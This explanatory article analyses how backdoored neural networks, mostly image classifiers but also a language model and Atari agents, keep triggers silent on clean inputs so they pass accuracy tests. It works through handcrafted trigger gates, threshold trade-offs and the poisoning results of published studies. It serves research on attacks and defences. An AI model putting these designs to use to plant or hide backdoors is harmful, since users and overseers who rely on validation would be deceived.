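# How backdoored neural networks keep their triggers silent on clean inputs

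## What does it mean for a backdoor to be silent on clean inputs?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a trained neural network give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase. On clean inputs, to which nobody has added the trigger, the network behaves much like any other trained for the same job. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples that carry the trigger and a false label. Someone who controls the training process or the finished network can also plant one directly.

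The US standards institute, NIST (2025), credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The paper used a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. One attack aimed to make the network classify every triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. A network trained without the backdoor got 0.50% of the clean test images wrong, and the backdoored network got 0.48% wrong. The backdoored network's clean accuracy (the share of clean test inputs that a network classifies correctly) was therefore 99.52%. Its attack success rate (the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output) was 99.44%.

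The same researchers backdoored a detector of US traffic signs, this time using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Accuracy changed more for some individual classes, falling from 88.3% to 82.9% on clean speed-limit signs and rising from 91.0% to 93.3% on clean warning signs. A backdoor that fired by mistake would have made the detector label other signs as speed limits, its target class, rather than mislabel speed-limit signs, so something else in the training probably caused these changes.

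An attacker keeps a network's behaviour on clean inputs intact so that the network passes the user's tests. Gu and colleagues describe a user who hands the training to an outside firm, or downloads a finished network, and does not fully trust the result. The user measures the network's accuracy on held-out labelled examples and accepts it only if it reaches a target. Since the user does not know the trigger, those examples are all clean, and the network passes only if the backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs high enough. Gu, Liu and colleagues conclude in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* that validation testing cannot detect the attack. By contrast, poisoning that degrades a model across the board usually shows up in its standard performance metrics, according to NIST. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*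 that typical evaluations can also miss a backdoor in a language model, because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that performs its main task on inputs without the trigger and the attacker's task on inputs with it, using the same set of outputs for both. The definition concerns only the model's final answers, so it places no condition on what the internal units do.

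### From units to labels

A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers that arrive from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the incoming numbers, and training sets the weights w and the bias b. The unit applies a nonlinear function to z, very often the ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs zero for negative pre-activations and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 and 1, with weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5. Its pre-activation is 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it outputs zero. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) call such a unit dormant and a unit with a positive output active. They found backdoor units that were dormant on clean inputs.

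The last layer computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the label is always the class with the highest score. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

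The backdoor pathway is the chain of units that carries the trigger signal from the input to the output. We can define its effect on a given input as the difference between the network's scores when it runs normally and its scores when the pathway's units are held at zero. In practice, the hard part is finding the pathway, especially when the network also uses the same units for its intended task.

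### Three levels of silence

The strictest standard is *pathway silence*: on clean inputs, the pathway's units output zero. They then contribute nothing to any score.

Under *score silence*, the units respond to clean inputs, but the class scores barely change. The units' outgoing connections may be weak, or their contributions may cancel out. The pathway may also raise all the scores by about the same amount. This changes the scores but barely affects the probabilities, so for most purposes the backdoor is just as silent.

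*Label silence* asks for less again. The scores may move noticeably, so long as the class on top stays on top.

A backdoor can be silent by one of these standards and far from silent by another. In a made-up example, a three-class classifier receives a clean image of a stop sign. Its backdoor pathway ends in one unit that feeds only the speed-limit score, through a weight of 5. On the clean sign, this unit outputs 0.5, which adds 2.5 to the speed-limit score. When the trigger is added to the sign, the unit outputs 1.8, which adds 9.

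| Class | Score with the pathway held at zero | Score on the clean sign | Score on the triggered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Speed limit (target class) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| Warning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Resulting label** | stop | stop | speed limit |

The clean sign shows neither pathway silence nor score silence, because the last unit is active and the probability of "speed limit" rises from about 2% to about 18%. The label is still "stop", so the answer counts as correct in a test of clean accuracy. If every clean test image behaved this way, the pathway would be active on all of them, yet clean accuracy would be the same as with the pathway removed. Unchanged clean accuracy therefore does not prove that the pathway is inactive.

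Whether the label changes depends on the input as well as the backdoor. With the pathway at zero, "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4.0, and a push of 2.5 is too small to close the gap. For a stop sign photographed in fog, "stop" might lead by only 2.0, and the same push would flip the label. A leak that changes none of a confident classifier's labels can therefore change many of a less confident one's.

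Real networks fall at both ends of this scale. In the last convolutional layer of one backdoored traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that became active only when the trigger was present. This looks like pathway silence, at least in that layer. However, they plotted activations averaged over many clean images, and the average could be near zero even if a few of those images activated the units.

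A backdoored object detector can perform well on clean images even when its intermediate predictions are abnormal. Object detectors first propose many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and then remove the duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considered only backdoored detectors that still performed well on clean images, and counted the classes among their candidate boxes before duplicates were removed. The counts stayed close to the class frequencies of the training data in detectors without a backdoor, but drifted away from them in backdoored detectors, even though the images contained no trigger. Across 288 detectors, this drift distinguished the two groups with an average accuracy of 96.99%, although the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on those same detectors.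 They compared whole networks, so the drift may come from the poisoned training in general rather than from the backdoor's pathway in particular.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, reach a related conclusion from ten attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network backdoored with a BadNets-style patch had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for a network without a backdoor, and the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images. Inside the network, triggered images were clearly separated from clean ones, and the backdoor was concentrated in a few identifiable channels. Most of these measurements need the trigger, so they do not capture leakage, which is any measurable effect of the backdoor on the network's response to clean inputs. But they show that a network can pass the user's accuracy test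 and still look abnormal when someone inspects its internals.

Label silence is enough for an attacker whose victim checks only accuracy. Score silence also matters if a defender can inspect the scores, and pathway silence if the defender can inspect the units.

### False activations and what they cost

Label silence sometimes fails too. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the full trigger on which the backdoor's pathway still responds strongly enough to force the attacker's output.

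The rate means little unless we know which inputs it covers. In the early paper *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of their digit images is always dark unless someone adds the trigger, and took this to rule out false positives. The check shows that no clean image contains the trigger, but something else in a clean image could still activate the units that detect it. The low error on clean images is better evidence against this.

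A backdoor's false activation rate on partial triggers can differ greatly from its rate on clean inputs. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes face-recognition backdoors that require two triggers at once. The attack succeeded on 99.95% of images with both triggers and on 1.2% of images with only one. For faces with neither trigger, the available evidence is a clean accuracy of 97.83%, close to the 97.86% of a network without a backdoor.

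Souly and colleagues measure false activations separately on clean prompts and on prompts with lookalike triggers. One of their backdoors makes a language model switch from English to German. Their "near-trigger accuracy" is the share of prompts with a similar but different trigger on which the model does not switch, so one minus that figure is the false activation rate on lookalikes. Their clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free generations without a switch. If the model would almost never switch languages without the backdoor, one minus this figure gives the false activation rate on clean prompts.

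For an ordinary classifier, clean accuracy mixes false activations with honest mistakes, and it takes a short derivation to connect the two. Let f be the false activation rate on clean inputs, and let every false activation produce the target class. Now compare each affected input with the answer that the network would have given with the pathway held at zero. An input that the network had right, and that belongs to some other class, becomes an error. An input of the target class that the network had right stays right. An input of another class that the network had wrong stays wrong. If q is the share of affected inputs that were correctly classified and are not of the target class, then

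accuracy cost = f × q

The backdoor also corrects any affected input of the target class that the network would otherwise have misclassified. If r is the share of affected inputs corrected this way, the net drop in clean accuracy is f × (q − r). In an accurate network, r is tiny.

Suppose that a network sorts ten equally common classes with 99.5% accuracy, and that its backdoor fires on a random 1% of clean inputs. The fraction q of these activations that turn a correct answer into an error is 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.9, so accuracy drops by about 0.9 percentage points. The error rate would nearly triple, and an attentive user would notice. If the backdoor fires on only 0.1% of clean inputs, accuracy drops by 0.09 points, or nine extra errors in 10,000 images. That increase is too small to notice given how much clean error varies between networks. Across the 90 single-target digit attacks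 that Gu and colleagues ran, it ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the baseline network without a backdoor.

A visible drop in clean accuracy also doesn't have to come from false activations. Tajalli and colleagues tested an attack called WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, on a dataset with 100 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 73.3% to 66.8%. If the backdoor fired on clean images at random, it would have to fire on about 9% of them to explain the loss. That may have happened, or the poisoned training may have produced a worse classifier, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

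The same arithmetic limits an attacker's choice of trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider triggers that occur naturally, such as a certain name in a film review or a rare colour of car. These triggers activate the backdoor as designed on inputs that nobody has altered, but the user still counts the results as errors. We can estimate the damage by replacing f with the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require this share to be small because the main task and the backdoor task have different correct answers on those inputs, so no network can get both right.

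Under this formula, a backdoor can also fire often on clean inputs while barely reducing accuracy. If nearly all the clean inputs that activate it already belong to the target class, q is close to zero. With a false activation rate of 5% and a q of 0.02, accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

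## How can a ReLU unit stay at zero until the trigger appears?

A sufficiently negative bias keeps a ReLU unit at zero on almost any input. It is harder to find weights that let the trigger, and very little else, overcome that bias. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, built such a unit by editing the weights of trained image classifiers, without data or further training. Because a formula sets the unit's weights and bias, we can work out exactly which inputs activate it. The same arithmetic applies to a unit that learns to detect a trigger from poisoned data, although training sets its weights.

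### A unit that measures distance from the trigger

The trigger here is a small patch of pixels. The unit, which Cao and colleagues call a backdoor switch, sits in the network's first layer. Its weights are zero for every pixel outside the patch, so the rest of the image cannot affect it. From the pixels inside the patch it computes

s = max(0, Σ wₙ(xₙ − δₙ) + λ)

where xₙ is the value of pixel n in the image, δₙ is the value of that pixel in the trigger, wₙ is the weight and λ is a small positive margin. This is an ordinary ReLU unit with a bias of λ − Σ wₙδₙ. If the patch contains the exact trigger, every difference is zero and the unit outputs λ, whatever the rest of the image shows.

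On a clean image, the sum has to be negative enough to cancel λ, and an arbitrary trigger would not guarantee this. Suppose the trigger sets two pixels to 0.5 and both weights are 1. A clean image with values of 0.2 and 0.8 at those pixels gives differences of −0.3 and +0.3. These sum to zero, so the unit outputs λ, as it would if the trigger were present.

Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the trigger to the weights. Each trigger pixel has the highest allowed value where its weight is positive and the lowest elsewhere. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the trigger is a pattern of pure black and pure white. A clean pixel can then never add more to the sum than the trigger pixel in the same position.

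Their Lemma 1 follows from this. For a positive weight, δₙ is 1 and xₙ cannot exceed it, so wₙ(xₙ − δₙ) is zero or negative. For a negative weight, δₙ is 0 and xₙ cannot be lower, so the product is again zero or negative. Every term therefore equals −|wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|, and the pre-activation is

z = λ − D, where D = Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|

D is the weighted distance between the patch and the trigger. The unit outputs zero exactly when D is at least λ, because differences in separate pixels add up and never cancel.

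### Nine pixels

For a patch of three by three pixels with five weights of +1, four weights of −1 and a λ of 0.1, the trigger has five white pixels and four black ones.

| Content of the patch | Distance D | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trigger with every pixel off by 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trigger with every pixel off by 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0 |
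| Trigger with one pixel turned mid-grey | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| All black | 5 | −4.9 | 0 |

If each pixel in a random patch is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the patch has about a 3 in 10¹⁵ chance of opening this gate. Every trigger pixel is either 0 or 1, so its distance from the random pixel is also uniform between 0 and 1. The gate opens if the nine distances add up to less than 0.1. With one pixel, the probability would be 0.1. With two, it would be the area of a small triangle in the corner of a unit square, 0.1²/2, and with three, the volume of a small pyramid in the corner of a unit cube, 0.1³/6. With nine pixels, it is 0.1⁹/9!.

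Cao and colleagues use a simpler upper bound on the probability, (2λ/α)ᵉ/e!, for a trigger of e pixels whose weights all have magnitude at least α. The bound counts a whole diamond-shaped region around the trigger, but only 1/2ᵉ of that region contains valid pixel values because the trigger lies at a corner of the space of possible patches. In the nine-pixel example, the bound is 512 times the exact probability but still only about 1.4 in 10¹².

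Unlike uniform noise, real images tend to have similar values in neighbouring pixels, and many contain large areas of pure black or white, so the uniform estimate can be wrong in either direction. In the digit images of Gu and colleagues, the bottom right corner is always dark. If it is fully black, D is 5 on every clean digit, and the gate in the example never opens there. If all nine weights are negative instead, the trigger becomes an all-black patch, D is 0 on every clean digit, and the gate is always open. The uniform estimate is 3 in 10¹⁵ in both cases, because it measures how small the set of gate-opening patches is. It is a poor guide to how often ordinary images contain one.

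In a convolutional network, a clean image has more chances to activate the unit, because the unit's weights form a filter that the network applies at many positions in the image. A three-by-three filter fits into a 28-by-28-pixel image at 676 positions, and a match at any of them produces a positive output. This also helps the attacker. Cao and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded every time after they moved the trigger to another part of the image.

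Cao and colleagues counted how many clean test images opened the gate in each of ten networks, using a trigger of four by four pixels and a λ of 0.1. In nine of the networks, none did. In the tenth, a convolutional network that classifies small pictures of clothing, one of the 10,000 test images opened it. No image opened the gate in a network without convolutions tested on the same pictures. This is consistent with the idea that extra positions add risk, but a single image is weak evidence.

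The largest counts come from two networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. None of the 50,000 clean test photographs opened the gate in either network. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.006% here. That is very low for any practical purpose, but 50,000 photographs are far too few to confirm a rate close to 3 in 10¹⁵.

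### A shut gate is the same as a deleted one

The switch alone does not change any label, so Cao and colleagues extend it into a pathway with one unit in each hidden layer. Each later unit takes its input only from the pathway unit before it, multiplies that input by a positive number and has no bias. The last unit's output raises the score of the target class and lowers all the other scores. If the switch outputs zero, every later unit also outputs zero, and the pathway does not change any score.

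Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 follows directly: on any input that leaves the gate shut, the backdoored network gives exactly the same output as it would with the pathway's units deleted. This property is called pathway silence. They also use the equality to prove limits on what some defences can detect.

The theorem compares the backdoored network with the network minus those units, rather than with the original. The units served other functions before the attacker took them over, and the backdoored network loses those functions. The results below show the effect of that loss. CIFAR-10 is the set of small photographs introduced earlier, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers.

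| Network and images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Clean test images that opened the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without convolutions, digits | 96.49% | 95.51% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.03% | 99.01% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Convolutional network, clothing | 90.09% | 89.55% | 1 of 10,000 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0 of 10,000 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0 of 12,630 |
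| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.13% | 73.51% | 0 of 50,000 |

The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images in every case. The ImageNet network lost 2.62 percentage points of accuracy on 50,000 clean photographs, a net increase of 1,310 errors. The gate did not open on any of these photographs, so the whole loss comes from the missing units.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on its spare capacity. The small digit network has a single hidden layer of 32 units, and losing one lowered its accuracy by about a percentage point. The much larger convolutional digit network lost 0.02 points. Cao and colleagues chose the units largely at random because they had no data to show which ones mattered least. They suspect that a random choice does more harm on ImageNet because the task is more complex.

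Exact equality also depends on the ReLU. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Its output dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs and approaches zero for very negative ones, so a GELU pathway would pass a small signal on clean inputs. Cao and colleagues argue that the effect on the labels should be small, but they do not test this. The effect would depend on the size of the pathway's last weights, which multiply whatever signal reaches them.

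### What a strict threshold costs

A small λ keeps the gate shut for damaged triggers as well as clean images. In the nine-pixel example, the gate stays shut if the trigger's pixels are off by more than 0.011 on average, which is about 3 steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Image compression or a camera can easily cause errors of that size. Cao and colleagues paste the trigger into the image digitally, so the distance D is exactly zero in every triggered image. Any positive λ is then enough to open the gate, and their attack succeeds every time. When they raised λ too far, the attack still worked, but clean images began to open the gate and clean accuracy fell.

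The sticky-note trigger of Gu and colleagues looks different in every photograph of a stop sign. A ReLU unit that detects the trigger has to activate despite that variation, which also makes clean inputs more likely to activate it.

We can put numbers on this trade-off with a simple model. Leave the bias out for a moment and suppose that the unit's weighted sum follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean inputs. The trigger shifts the mean to m and leaves the spread unchanged. A bias of −t then makes t the threshold, because the unit outputs more than zero only if the sum exceeds t. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

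false firing rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − m)

| Threshold t | Clean inputs that fire the unit | Triggers missed if m = 6 | Triggers missed if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |

With a threshold of 3, the unit fires on 0.13% of clean inputs. It misses 0.13% of triggered inputs if the trigger shifts the mean to 6, and 16% if the trigger shifts it only to 4. Raising the threshold makes the unit fire on fewer clean inputs but miss more triggered ones. To reduce both errors, the attacker needs a trigger that differs more from clean inputs, or weights that separate the two better. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten does not help, because it stretches both distributions equally.

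A false firing rate of 0.13% would reduce accuracy only slightly even if every false firing changed the label, and most are too weak to change it. With a threshold of 3, a clean input that fires the unit exceeds the threshold by only 0.28 on average, whereas a trigger with a mean of 6 exceeds it by about 3.

If the unit must output at least 1.5 to raise the target class's score above the correct class's, the sum has to reach 4.5. About 3 clean inputs in a million reach that level, but the backdoor now also fails on 7% of triggers. The threshold for changing a label therefore depends on both the unit's bias and the correct class's lead.

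Real weighted sums may not follow a normal distribution, and the normal approximation is least reliable in the tails, where these small percentages come from. Clean inputs that resemble the trigger can make the upper tail much fatter.

### Gates that attackers tune on data

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also edit a finished network by hand, but they guide the changes with a few dozen to a few hundred example inputs. They run the examples through the network with and without the trigger, then fit one normal curve to a unit's clean activations and another to its triggered ones. They define the unit's separation as 1 minus the area where the two curves overlap. Separation ranges from 0, when the unit responds to triggered and clean inputs alike, to 1, when the curves do not overlap.

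Even for the best units in an ordinary network, activations on clean and triggered inputs overlap considerably, so Hong and colleagues adjust the weights until the separation exceeds 0.99. They strengthen the connections from earlier units that already respond differently to the trigger, and sometimes weaken the others. This changes the two distributions relative to each other, which scaling all the weights equally could not do. If both distributions have the same spread, a separation of 0.99 puts their means about 5.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the means would misclassify 0.5% of clean inputs and 0.5% of triggered ones.

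Hong and colleagues then set the threshold with a "guard bias" of −μ − kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's clean activations. They introduced it to help the backdoor survive further training, but it also keeps the unit at zero on most clean inputs. Their experiments used k values of about 1 to 3. If the clean activations are normally distributed, the unit fires on 16% of clean inputs when k is 1 and on 0.13% when k is 3. The lower values are less risky than these rates suggest because the backdoor uses several units, and one weak false firing rarely changes the label.

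Data also help an attacker choose units that can be taken over with little loss of clean accuracy. Hong and colleagues switch units off one at a time and pick those whose removal lowers accuracy least. They found that removing any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network lowered accuracy by at most 5%. With a white square as the trigger, the attack lowered a digit classifier's clean accuracy from 97% to 95% and succeeded on 100% of triggered images. A similar network for photographs of house numbers kept its clean accuracy of 81%, and the attack succeeded on 96% of triggered images.

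Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same digit network, which had a clean accuracy of 96.49%. The handcrafted backdoor reduced clean accuracy to 95.29% and had an attack success rate of 94.59%. Their own backdoor reduced it to 95.51% and had a success rate of 100%. The figures do not show how much of the handcrafted backdoor's accuracy loss came from false firing and how much came from edits that changed what other units compute.

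A third design replaces the single switch with a small network. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, train a very narrow network, only one or two channels wide, to output 0 on clean inputs and 100 on triggered ones. The training minimises the average of

s(x)² + α(s(x′) − 100)²

where s is the narrow network's output, x is a clean input, x′ is the same input with the trigger, and α sets how much a missed trigger counts relative to a response to a clean input. The trade-off between false firing and misses is thus part of the training objective. The narrow network then takes the place of an equally narrow slice of the victim's network. It has no connections to the rest, except that its output feeds the score of the target class. In ten versions of VGG-16, a common 16-layer image classifier, the slice made up less than 0.05% of the network. Clean accuracy fell by an average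 of 0.31 points, and the attack succeeded on 96.01% of triggered images.

Training with squared error pushes the clean outputs towards zero but does not make them exactly zero. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) shows the outputs of one such subnet on ImageNet. The subnet distinguished triggered images from clean ones, but the gap between the two groups was less than 0.1, and the clean outputs were not centred on zero. A larger weight on the subnet's output widens the gap, and a lower bias on the target class's score cancels the offset. The subnet still responds to every clean image, but the lower bias cancels most of that response in the target class's score.

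The damage from losing units can vary widely between networks. In the longer paper, Qi and colleagues put a backdoor subnet into ten separately trained copies of ResNet-110, a deep but narrow network, for CIFAR-10. The median drop in clean accuracy was 3.45 points, compared with 0.24 for the wider VGG-16. The smallest drop was from 93.08% to 91.72%, and the largest was from 93.33% to 27.88%. The subnet takes no input from the rest of the network, so it gives the same output on a given image in every copy. The differences between copies must therefore come from the rest of each network, most plausibly from how much it relied on the units it lost.

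In one experiment, Qi and colleagues traced the threshold trade-off on real images. The trigger was a photo filter that changes the look of the whole picture, and the subnet could not cleanly separate filtered photographs from ordinary ones. They obtained a series of backdoors from one VGG-16 network by changing only the output weight and the bias. The network's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 73.36% before the attack.

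| Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Correct class among the five highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 92.36% | 63.01% | 89.86% |
| 80.79% | 65.99% | 89.90% |
| 67.82% | 67.68% | 89.93% |
| 38.45% | 69.55% | 90.00% |
| 17.97% | 70.21% | 90.07% |

Raising the attack success rate from 18% to 92% lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points. The last column shows that the correct class stayed in the top five almost as often as before, as we would expect if the lost accuracy came from false firings that lift the target class into first place and push the correct class down to second. Damage to the network's ability to recognise objects should have pushed the correct class out of the top five more often.

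With a fixed patch as the trigger, the same network kept 72.63% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 99.91% of triggered images. With a printed trigger meant for real scenes, clean accuracy was 67.17%, and the attack succeeded on 21 of 28 photographs (75%).

### A gate that runs on every frame

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, put the switch of Cao and colleagues into agents that play Atari games. Each agent is a network that chooses an action based on the latest frames of the game, and the backdoor makes it choose the attacker's action when the trigger is on the screen. Across six games, the agents took that action 99.25% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they kept 100% of their normal performance in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, 94% in Beam Rider, 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Qbert.

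Vyas and colleagues carry Theorem 1 over to this setting. On clean inputs, the backdoored agent earns the same expected reward as an agent without the pathway's units. They also bound the cost of losing those units:

|J − Jₚ| ≤ 2r [γd/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

J and Jₚ are the expected total rewards of the original agent and of the agent without the units, and r is the largest reward for a single step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At each step, d measures how much the two agents' games differ. σ is the amount of randomness in the agent's actions, and B grows with the size of the deleted weights.

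The bound confirms that removing the smallest weights does the least harm, and that small differences build up over a long game. With a γ of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. However, the proof covers a network with one hidden layer and actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas an Atari agent processes images and picks from a short list of moves, so the proof cannot explain why the harm was greater in Qbert than in Pong.

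False firings add up over a game in the same way. In the normal model, a threshold of 3 gives a false firing rate of 0.13% per input, which is harmless in a classifier that labels one photograph at a time. Over 1,000 frames, that rate produces 1.35 false firings on average and, if the frames are independent, a 74% chance of at least one. Consecutive frames look alike, though, so false firings would probably come in bursts, which could do more harm than a single wrong move.

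The threshold has to rise to about 4.3 to bring the chance of any false firing in 1,000 frames down to 1%. The unit then misses about 4% of the frames that contain a trigger with a mean of 6. An attacker can easily tolerate these misses if the trigger stays on the screen, because the backdoor has another chance to fire on the next frame.

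## Why does training on poisoned data produce a gate that spares clean accuracy?

When a backdoor comes from poisoned data, training, rather than a person, sets the threshold of the unit that detects the trigger. Training changes every weight and bias in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The loss goes up if the unit responds to clean examples from classes other than the target class, or if it fails to respond to poisoned examples.

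Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the target class's score is p − 1 for an example with the target label and p for any other example, where p is the probability that the network gives the target class. If p is 2% both for a clean image of another class and for a poisoned copy with the target label, the slope is 0.02 for the clean image and −0.98 for the poisoned copy. Now suppose a ReLU unit feeds the target score through a positive weight. Other things being equal, a training step pushes the unit's response up on the poisoned copy 49 times as hard as it pushes the response down on the clean image.

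Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input that arrives through it. If the trigger's pixels are dark in clean images, only poisoned images change the weights on those pixels. The bias affects every image, so when poisoned images raise it, the target class becomes more probable on clean images too, which strengthens the gradient that lowers the bias again. Large weights on the trigger and a low bias reduce the loss on both clean and poisoned images.

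The ReLU's slope is zero when its output is zero, so a clean image that leaves the unit silent no longer affects the unit's weights or bias. Clean training images from other classes therefore push the unit's output down only as far as zero, which doesn't guarantee a safety margin for new images. Clean images of the target class don't push it down at all, since a higher target score reduces their loss.

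A simple inequality limits how much poisoning can harm clean performance. If a share ε of the training data is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poisoned loss. Since neither part can be negative, the clean loss is at most the average loss divided by 1 − ε. With a poison rate of 1%, the clean loss can exceed the average by only about 1%. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for a single poisoned example among n, where the factor is 1/(1 − 1/n). *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds for both clean and triggered data. Such bounds apply to any model that fits the poisoned data well, whether or not it contains a gate.

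### A gate with three units

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, describe a network small enough to show what such a gate could look like. Its inputs have d + 1 features. On clean data, the first feature, x₁, is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the other d features has mean η in the positive class and −η in the negative class, also with standard deviation 1. Two ReLU units together compute the average m of these d features, and the sign of m gives the class. The accuracy is Φ(η√d), or 99.87% if η is 3/√d.

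The attacker takes examples from the negative class, sets x₁ to a positive value ψ and labels them positive. The two units ignore x₁, so they get nearly all of these examples wrong. A third unit corrects this:

output = max(0, x₁ − c)/d

The gate's bias, −c/d, is negative. The network multiplies the gate's output by a weight w and adds the result to m. On a typical poisoned example, m is −η, so the label flips if w(ψ − c)/d is greater than η.

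A negative bias is not enough by itself to protect clean accuracy. Chan and Ong list the third unit's pre-activation as negative for both clean classes, but they require only that c lie between 0 and ψ. When c is 1, the unit fires on 16% of clean inputs. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on ψ. If w is twice the minimum, a typical negative-class input flips once x₁ passes the midpoint between c and ψ. About 6.7% of such inputs flip when c is 1 and ψ is 2, compared with about 3 in a million when c is 3 and ψ is 6.

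The gate's threshold avoids almost all of the clean accuracy loss that a linear term would cause. If ψ stays at 6 and η at 3/√d, but the third unit is replaced with a linear term that adds ηx₁/3 to the score, the trigger again adds 2η. The attack then succeeds on 99.87% of triggered inputs, just as it does with a c of 3. However, the linear term also adds noise to the score of every clean input, which lowers clean accuracy from 99.87% to 98.3%.

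Chan and Ong also conclude that backdoor units need much larger weights than other units when d is large, but this depends on how they scaled the third unit. Multiplying its input weight and bias by d and dividing w by d makes w small without changing the network's output or its sensitivity to any feature. While the third unit is active, a small change in x₁ moves the score w times as much as the same change in any other feature, where w is the value before rescaling. If c is 3, ψ is 6 and there are 100 ordinary features, w is 20. This extra sensitivity disappears on clean inputs that leave the unit at zero.

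Chan and Ong chose the weights by hand, so their example shows that a gate can reduce the loss, but not that training would find one. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) trained a similarly simple ReLU network on data without a backdoor. Each input had 200 noisy features, and one picked at random carried a signal of 3 or −3. A good network needs a negative bias here to block noise from the other features.

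The bias started at zero and barely moved at learning rates (step sizes) of 0.000025 and 0.00025, but it clearly fell at 0.0025. For a simplified version of the training process, Ahn and colleagues proved that the bias ends up very close to zero below a learning rate of about 25/d², where d is the number of features, and clearly negative above it. For 200 features, that rate is about 0.0006. If the same holds for trigger detectors, two networks trained on the same poisoned data at different learning rates could end up with quite different thresholds.

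### A neuron with an exact solution

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve for the weights that minimise the loss of a single neuron. To make this possible, they use a square in place of a ReLU. The data consist of two equally common classes with Gaussian noise. The attacker takes some examples from one class, the source, adds the trigger to them and relabels them as the other class, the target.

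Their model allows any number of input features. If the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, though, only two coordinates matter once we rescale the inputs so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One coordinate, s, measures position along the line between the classes. The other, t, measures position along the trigger's direction. The neuron computes

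f = w₁s + w₂t + (β/2)t² + c

and assigns the source class if f is positive and the target class if it is negative. Training minimises the average of (f − y)², where the label y is 1 for the source class and −1 for the target class.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Distance of each class's mean from the midpoint between them, in standard deviations of the noise |
| A | Distance that the trigger moves an input along t, in the same units |
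| π | Share of the source class that the attacker poisons (not the number 3.14) |
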